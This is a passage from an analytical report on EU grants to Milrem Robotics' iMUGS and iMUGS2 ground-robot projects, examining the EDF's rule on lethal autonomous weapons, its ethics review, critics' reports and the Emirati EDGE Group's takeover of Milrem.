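In May 2020 the Belgian peace group Vredesactie asked the Commission for the documents from those checks. The Commission refused, and Vredesactie complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions treat the public. The inquiry covered the 2019 call for proposals that iMUGS won. The Ombudsman's staff inspected a sample that included two proposals, but the published decision does not identify them.

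The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1839/2020/OAM*, from March 2021, reports that on compliance with international law, the documents contained only a yes or a no, which a project officer had marked with an X. When the answer was yes, nobody had recorded the reasons. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, called the lack of a detailed assessment "a cause for some concern".

O'Reilly also found no maladministration, because the complaint was about access to documents and the Commission had reasonable grounds to withhold them. The Commission had argued that publishing the evaluations could expose weaknesses in military technology and harm the applicants commercially. This was a fair reason to keep the proposals secret, but it does not explain why the Commission kept no internal record of its legal reasoning. The Ombudsman welcomed the plan for an ethics assessment in the EDF and urged the Commission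 to make it as transparent as possible.

Akkerman and colleagues go further and say that the absence of ethics reviews in the EDIDP "clearly violates" the laws of war. That seems too strong, because the duty they cite, to review new weapons, falls on states that develop or acquire them. A government that bought an armed vehicle based on iMUGS would still have to do its own review, and Belgium, one of the seven countries in the project, has a body that carries out such reviews.

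For iMUGS, the timing of the check probably mattered more than its brevity. A vehicle that navigates, carries supplies and communicates with other vehicles raises few problems under the laws of war, so it was easy to answer "yes" in 2020. The difficult questions arise when someone fits a gun and decides how much of the targeting to automate. Even a thorough check of the original proposal could not have settled them.

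### Milrem's case for joint development

Milrem defended the grant as efficient. In Shephard Media's *Milrem Robotics to lead iMUGS development*, its chief executive, Kuldar Väärsi, called the project an excellent example of how Europe can develop advanced technology together without scattering its resources. He credited EU defence funding with bringing together what member states needed and what European industry could make. He was commenting on the award almost two years before Akkerman and colleagues published their report, so he was not replying to them.

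Väärsi has a good point if European armies are going to buy ground robots anyway, since a shared design should be cheaper than seven national ones. ENAAT does not accept that premise. It thinks the subsidies themselves lead to more weapons, and that a more efficient subsidy would make this worse.

Akkerman and colleagues also doubt that the cooperation is as real as it looks. They conjecture that companies lobby to get their own topics into the EU's calls for proposals, then apply for the money and may present existing technology as a new result. iMUGS seems to fit parts of this description. The call asked for a "multipurpose architecture for unmanned ground systems" that could team up with crewed vehicles, which is close to a description of the project, and the prototype used a vehicle that Milrem already sold.

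Both have innocent explanations. A winning application ought to match the call, and the EDIDP explicitly paid for upgrades to existing products. Akkerman and colleagues offer no evidence that Milrem influenced the wording. Still, the grant put Milrem's vehicle at the centre of an attempt to set a European standard, and the EU claimed no rights over the results.

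## The second EU grant, iMUGS2, and the rule on autonomous weapons

The first iMUGS project demonstrated ground robots on reconnaissance, evacuation and resupply missions. Its successor, iMUGS2, is explicitly about combat, and the European Defence Fund (EDF) is contributing nearly €50 million. Unlike the EDIDP, the EDF has a rule that excludes some lethal autonomous weapons from funding. iMUGS2 probably complies, partly because the rule is narrow.

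### What iMUGS2 is meant to produce

Milrem and its partners applied for the iMUGS2 grant in November 2024. Their press release, published by Joint Forces News as *Consortium Submits Proposal to Develop iMUGS* (2024), listed lethality among the capabilities they wanted to improve, along with mobility, survivability, logistics and several others. They promised "combat-ready" vehicles that armies could buy by 2030, plans for how an infantry battalion would use them alongside drones, and a shared architecture that could also be used to convert crewed vehicles. A 72-hour trial is supposed to show that the results work. The consortium had grown from 13 partners to 29, including FN Herstal and Kongsberg, whose weapon stations Milrem's vehicles already carry.

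iMUGS2 was approved in late April 2025, according to the consortium's press release in Joint Forces News, *iMUGS Consortium Secures European Funding* (2025). The European Commission formally awarded the grant on 24 September in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.9.2025* (2025), which gives the project up to €49,999,962.95, about 91% of its estimated cost of €54,895,060.73. The partners launched iMUGS2 that November, and it runs until 2028, according to the Czech Technical University's *Integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System 2 (iMUGS2)*.

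The same decision puts COMBATS, a rival proposal led by the Spanish company Sener, on a reserve list. COMBATS met all the criteria and was not funded only because there was not enough money. The EU would probably have funded a similar project if Milrem had not applied, so an objection to EU-funded combat robots applies to the call for proposals at least as much as to Milrem.

### Does Milrem's autonomy still serve only mobility?

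Milrem told PAX in 2019 that humans should keep control over all weapons and that its own systems used autonomy only for mobility. The mobility claim is harder to reconcile with iMUGS2 than the claim about human control.

The word "lethality" in a press release shows that the consortium has weapons in mind, but not that software would choose the target and attack it. A person could still aim and fire the weapons remotely, as with the usual weapon stations on THeMIS.

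The European Commission's *Call for EDF development actions implemented via actual cost grants* (2024) is more informative, although applicants had some freedom in how they met its requirements. The Commission wanted a ground system "with lethal effectors", meaning weapons. The vehicles should be able to detect, identify and track things around them without help, and tell enemy units from allied ones and from civilians. They should also defend soldiers against small drones, using onboard sensors that designate targets automatically. Applicants also had to analyse "a fully autonomous targeting process" and present possible solutions for autonomous targeting.

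That last requirement was to analyse such a process, which is different from building it. The Commission required a prototype and a demonstration of combat vehicles, but did not require the prototype to choose its targets and fire by itself. It wanted "appropriate human control" over the use of any weapon, though sensors could work autonomously.

The Commission's example of how to comply with the law of war is less reassuring. It suggested a manual function that lets a person override the system's "autonomous engagement", and called this a "human in the loop". But a person who can only override an attack, rather than having to approve it, is "on the loop".

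"Mobility only" therefore no longer describes the project Milrem leads. It could still describe Milrem's own software, since FN Herstal or Kongsberg might supply all the targeting functions, as FN Herstal did on the THeMIS shown in Paris in 2022. The consortium does not explain in its press releases how the partners divide this work.

None of this breaks Milrem's promise of human control. Milrem repeated that promise when it announced the first iMUGS agreement, but the consortium's announcements of November 2024, May 2025 and November 2025 do not mention who decides to fire. In the last, ASDNews' *European Consortium Launches iMUGS2 to Advance Interoperable Unmanned Ground Systems*, Milrem's Raul Rikk looks forward to "AI-based autonomous systems" operating together on the battlefield. The consortium should have been able to include the promise easily, since Milrem's ethics policy already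 requires partners to commit to human control.

The same question arises with a separate project, Combat Unmanned Ground Systems, which the European Defence Agency announced in February 2023. Shephard Media's *European Defence Agency ploughs millions into autonomy for combat UGVs* describes the €35.5 million project. Leonardo leads a group of 28 companies and institutes from nine countries. Over three years, they planned to develop add-on modules for navigation, command, communications and the use of weapons, fit them to five existing vehicles, including Milrem's THeMIS and Type-X, and test "highly autonomous combat UGVs".

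The project puts navigation and weapons functions on the same Milrem vehicles, though "highly autonomous" may refer mainly to driving, and a weapons module could just help a person to aim. Milrem's answer to PAX covered only its own software. A similar answer about these vehicles would leave out much of what they can do.

### What Article 10(6) excludes

The EDF's rule is in Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697*. Like the EDIDP, the fund cannot support products that international law prohibits. The article also excludes from funding the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets "when carrying out strikes against humans". The rule applies only to EU money, so companies and governments remain free to develop such weapons with other funds.

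The word "possibility" weakens the rule. Suppose a gun has a manual mode, in which a person judges each target, and an automatic mode, in which software finds and shoots people by itself. The gun offers the possibility of meaningful control, so on a literal reading the EU could fund it. A stricter reading could exclude the gun because nobody has meaningful control once the automatic mode is on. PAX's definition would also exclude it, because it covers any weapon that *can* select and attack targets without such control. The regulation defines neither "lethal autonomous weapons" nor "meaningful human control", so its text does not settle which reading is correct.

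The rule covers only "strikes against humans", so it does not apply to weapons that attack only objects, such as a gun that shoots down drones. The regulation does not specify whether an attack on a crewed vehicle counts as a strike against humans. Software may be designed to detect tanks rather than people, but an anti-tank missile is likely to kill the crew. This ambiguity could matter for Milrem, whose partners have fitted anti-tank missiles to THeMIS.

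There are also two exceptions, for early warning systems and for "countermeasures for defensive purposes". The anti-drone defence in the iMUGS2 call would not need either, because the rule covers only strikes on people. An early warning system doesn't strike anyone, so only the countermeasures exception can make a difference, and only for countermeasures that strike people. Someone could try to use this exception for an automatic gun that guards a military base against intruders.

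The European Parliament had wanted a broader exclusion. *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a discussion paper for Article 36, traces how the wording changed. The Commission's original proposal mentioned autonomous weapons only in its preamble. Parliament added a binding exclusion, very close to PAX's definition, for lethal autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control over "the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". By the time the regulation passed in 2021, lawmakers had inserted "the possibility for", limited the exclusion to strikes against humans and added the two exceptions. The final version may not cover a robot that finds and attacks crewed tanks on its own, which Parliament's version would have excluded from funding.

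### How the ethics review works

Article 10(6) sets out which projects are eligible. An eligible project must still pass an ethics review before the Commission signs the grant agreement.

The applicants begin with a self-assessment, answering general questions on subjects such as personal data, safety and AI. Those whose projects involve AI must give more detail. According to Turek, the guidelines include questions about which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the AI supports human decisions, the applicants must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of those decisions.

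The Commission then screens the proposals with the help of independent experts, including specialists in defence ethics. Proposals that raise serious issues can go on to a full ethics assessment. The Commission writes any conditions into the grant agreement and must reject a proposal it considers ethically unacceptable.

This clearly improves on the EDIDP's yes-or-no check. Its main weakness is that the screening relies on the self-assessment. A consortium that plays down its targeting software might avoid closer scrutiny, unless the experts notice a mismatch with the rest of the proposal.

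iMUGS2 must have passed the screening before its grant agreement, but the award decision contains no ethics findings on any of the 60 projects it lists.

### Applying the rule to a ground vehicle

If a UGV's software marks possible targets on a screen and an operator decides whether to fire, the software does part of the selecting. Article 10(6) does not exclude such a vehicle as long as the operator can realistically reject the software's suggestions.

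If the software marks 20 people at once and the operator has two seconds for each, the operator still presses the button but can hardly judge the targets. The vehicle might still be eligible, because a slower setting would make meaningful control possible. The ethics review is better suited to catching this problem, since the guidelines cover how humans will keep control in practice.

The table applies the EU rule and PAX's definition to several versions of the vehicle. The classifications are interpretations, because neither the Commission nor PAX has ruled on these examples.

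| Version of the vehicle | Can the EDF fund it? | Lethal autonomous weapon for PAX? |
|---|---|---|
| Software proposes human targets, and the operator has the time and information to refuse | Yes | No |
| Software proposes human targets, and the operator must approve each within two seconds | Probably, if a slower setting exists | Arguably |
| Software fires at people unless the operator overrides it | Depends on whether the override allows meaningful control | Yes, unless the override allows meaningful control |
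| Operator can switch between approving each shot and letting software fire at people | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes |
| Software fires at crewed tanks with no chance to intervene | Unclear | Yes |
| Software fires at people with no chance to intervene | No, unless it counts as a defensive countermeasure | Yes |

In the iMUGS2 call, the Commission suggests a manual override, which would produce a vehicle that fires unless someone stops it. Whether that is acceptable depends on details such as how much warning the operator gets and what the screen shows, neither of which the call specifies.

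### Two judgements of the fund

Turek, a lawyer at the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, views the rule partly favourably and describes the regulation as the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. All 27 EU governments voted for it, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. This gives treaty campaigners a useful argument, since these governments can hardly call the phrase unworkable after putting it into law.

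Turek also cautions that the exceptions need closer study and that the dangers of autonomous weapons go beyond systems that target people. Turek wants EDF officials to explain at international talks how they apply the test of meaningful human control in practice.

Centre Delàs and ENAAT tried to find out how the checks worked in practice and were much more critical. Brunet (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a report that happens to share its main title with Turek's paper, examined six projects from the fund's first call, in 2021:

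- EPC, a patrol ship;
- FAMOUS2, armoured vehicles;
- EPIIC, cockpits for fighter pilots;
- EICACS, cooperation between crewed and uncrewed aircraft;
- COUNTERACT, medical protection against chemical, biological and nuclear threats;
- EuroHAPS, airships and balloons for surveillance.

Together they received €396.7 million, or 34% of the money awarded in that call. (Brunet's executive summary says "nearly half", which is a mistake.)

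In May 2024, ENAAT asked the Commission for all documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects from the 2021 and 2022 calls. The Commission identified four general documents, one already public, and refused to release the other three. ENAAT appealed, and in August the Commission's Secretariat-General ordered their release. Brunet found little in them beyond lists of treaties and references.

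Two left-wing members of the European Parliament, Marc Botenga and Özlem Demirel, asked the Commission about the projects. Its answers were fairly specific about the medical project and the airships but vague about how the ship and the armoured vehicles would use AI. Demirel also asked whether the Commission had ever changed, suspended or rejected a project on ethical grounds. The Commission replied that it had not rejected any proposal that had received conditional approval, which only partly answered her question. It also refused to name the experts.

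Brunet makes a good case that outsiders cannot check the ethics review. The regulation requires the procedures to be "as transparent as possible", but the Commission at first refused to release even its general guidance. Brunet overstates the problem, however, by repeating the "box-ticking" charge from *Fanning the flames* and saying that the problems of the earlier programmes have not improved. The EDIDP had no ethics self-assessment. For EPIIC, the Commission said that a full assessment had led to ethical conditions in the grant agreement, and that it was monitoring them. Those conditions go beyond box-ticking, although outsiders cannot tell how strict they are.

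Brunet is also wrong to say that the regulation obliges member states to buy the results. For prototypes and testing, it requires only a stated intention to buy, as the EDIDP did.

Turek and Brunet disagree less than their tone suggests. Turek mostly examines the text of the law, while Brunet looks for evidence that the Commission applies it. Both want the Commission to show how it applies the law. Brunet also wants independent civilian committees to review every AI system the fund supports.

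### Milrem's place in these criticisms

Brunet's findings are about the fund and are not evidence against Milrem. The company appears in the body of the report only in a chart of the 15 largest recipients of money from the fund's two predecessors.

Milrem probably did not receive a grant for any of the six projects either. FAMOUS2 is the most likely candidate because it is the only one about land vehicles. But Shephard Media's *FAMOUS2 project receives €95 million to advance development of next-generation ground vehicles* lists participants from ten countries, and Estonia is not one of them. The Commission also told Parliament that FAMOUS2 would not design or build new unmanned armoured vehicles.

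A smaller role is harder to rule out. The European Commission's *European Defence Fund 2021 Calls for Proposals* (2022) says its project factsheets leave out subcontractors and affiliated companies. Cybernetica's *FAMOUS projects* shows that the Estonian firm has worked on FAMOUS2, although Estonia is not on the list. The other five projects are about ships, aircraft, airships and medicine, so a maker of ground robots is an unlikely partner.

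Turek and Brunet wrote before the EU selected iMUGS2 and don't discuss it. The later objections from ENAAT and Centre Delàs are also general. ENAAT's *Opacity and ethical shortfalls in first EDF projects* includes notices of a newsletter and a workshop. The July 2026 newsletter is about "privileges for arms dealers" and comes with factsheets on EU military spending. The workshop, planned for 1 December 2026, is on the arms industry's failure to provide "human security". The notices don't mention Milrem or iMUGS2. These arguments would apply to iMUGS2 as to any EDF grant, whether or not its vehicles targeted anything autonomously.

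### EDGE's purchase and the foreign-ownership rules

Milrem drew more individual scrutiny for its ownership than for its weapons. On 15 February 2023, the Emirati state-owned conglomerate EDGE Group announced that it had bought a majority stake in Milrem, which was still leading the first iMUGS project. The German tank maker Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, Milrem's chief executive Kuldar Väärsi and a group of Estonian investors kept minority stakes, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's defence firm EDGE acquires majority stake in Estonia's Milrem Robotics*.

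Sprenger (2023) reported in *EU scrutinizes Emirati takeover of Estonian robotics firm* that the Commission learned of the deal only that month, and the Estonian government only days before the announcement. Estonia's new law on screening foreign investment did not take effect until September, so the defence ministry had no role in reviewing the sale.

The EDF normally excludes companies controlled by a country that is neither in the EU nor an associated partner such as Norway, but it kept the EDIDP's exception for companies whose home government approves guarantees. The guarantees for each project must protect the results. They must also show that the owner cannot obstruct the work or restrict the resources it needs, and that neither the owner nor its country can access sensitive information.

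In Defense News' *Estonian firm's takeover by Emirati group tests joint EU defense rules* (2023), Milrem's spokesman Gert Hankewitz said that "clear legal boundaries" restricted what the company could share with EDGE, and that sensitive EU and NATO intellectual property would stay with Milrem. He added that the parties had negotiated the sale with current and future EU programmes in mind.

The Commission began its assessment in March and cleared Milrem in July. *EU issues verdict over Edge Group's takeover of Milrem Robotics* (Gosselin-Malo, 2023) quotes an EU official as saying that "the guarantees presented by Estonia make Milrem compliant". Väärsi responded that the company had very strict internal policies, which the Commission had now assessed. The verdict allowed Milrem to seek further EU grants. The guarantees apply to a particular project, so iMUGS2 would have needed its own if EDGE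 still controlled Milrem.

In the Defense News coverage, officials and journalists worried that European know-how might end up in Abu Dhabi through EDGE. The articles quote no campaign group, and Brunet's later report does not take up the matter, although EDGE's ownership bears directly on ENAAT's complaint about exports. The guarantees do little to meet that complaint, because the EDF, like the EDIDP, leaves decisions on arms exports to national governments. Estonia could license the sale of finished vehicles based on iMUGS2 to the United Arab Emirates, and such a sale would not in itself oblige Milrem to repay the grant.
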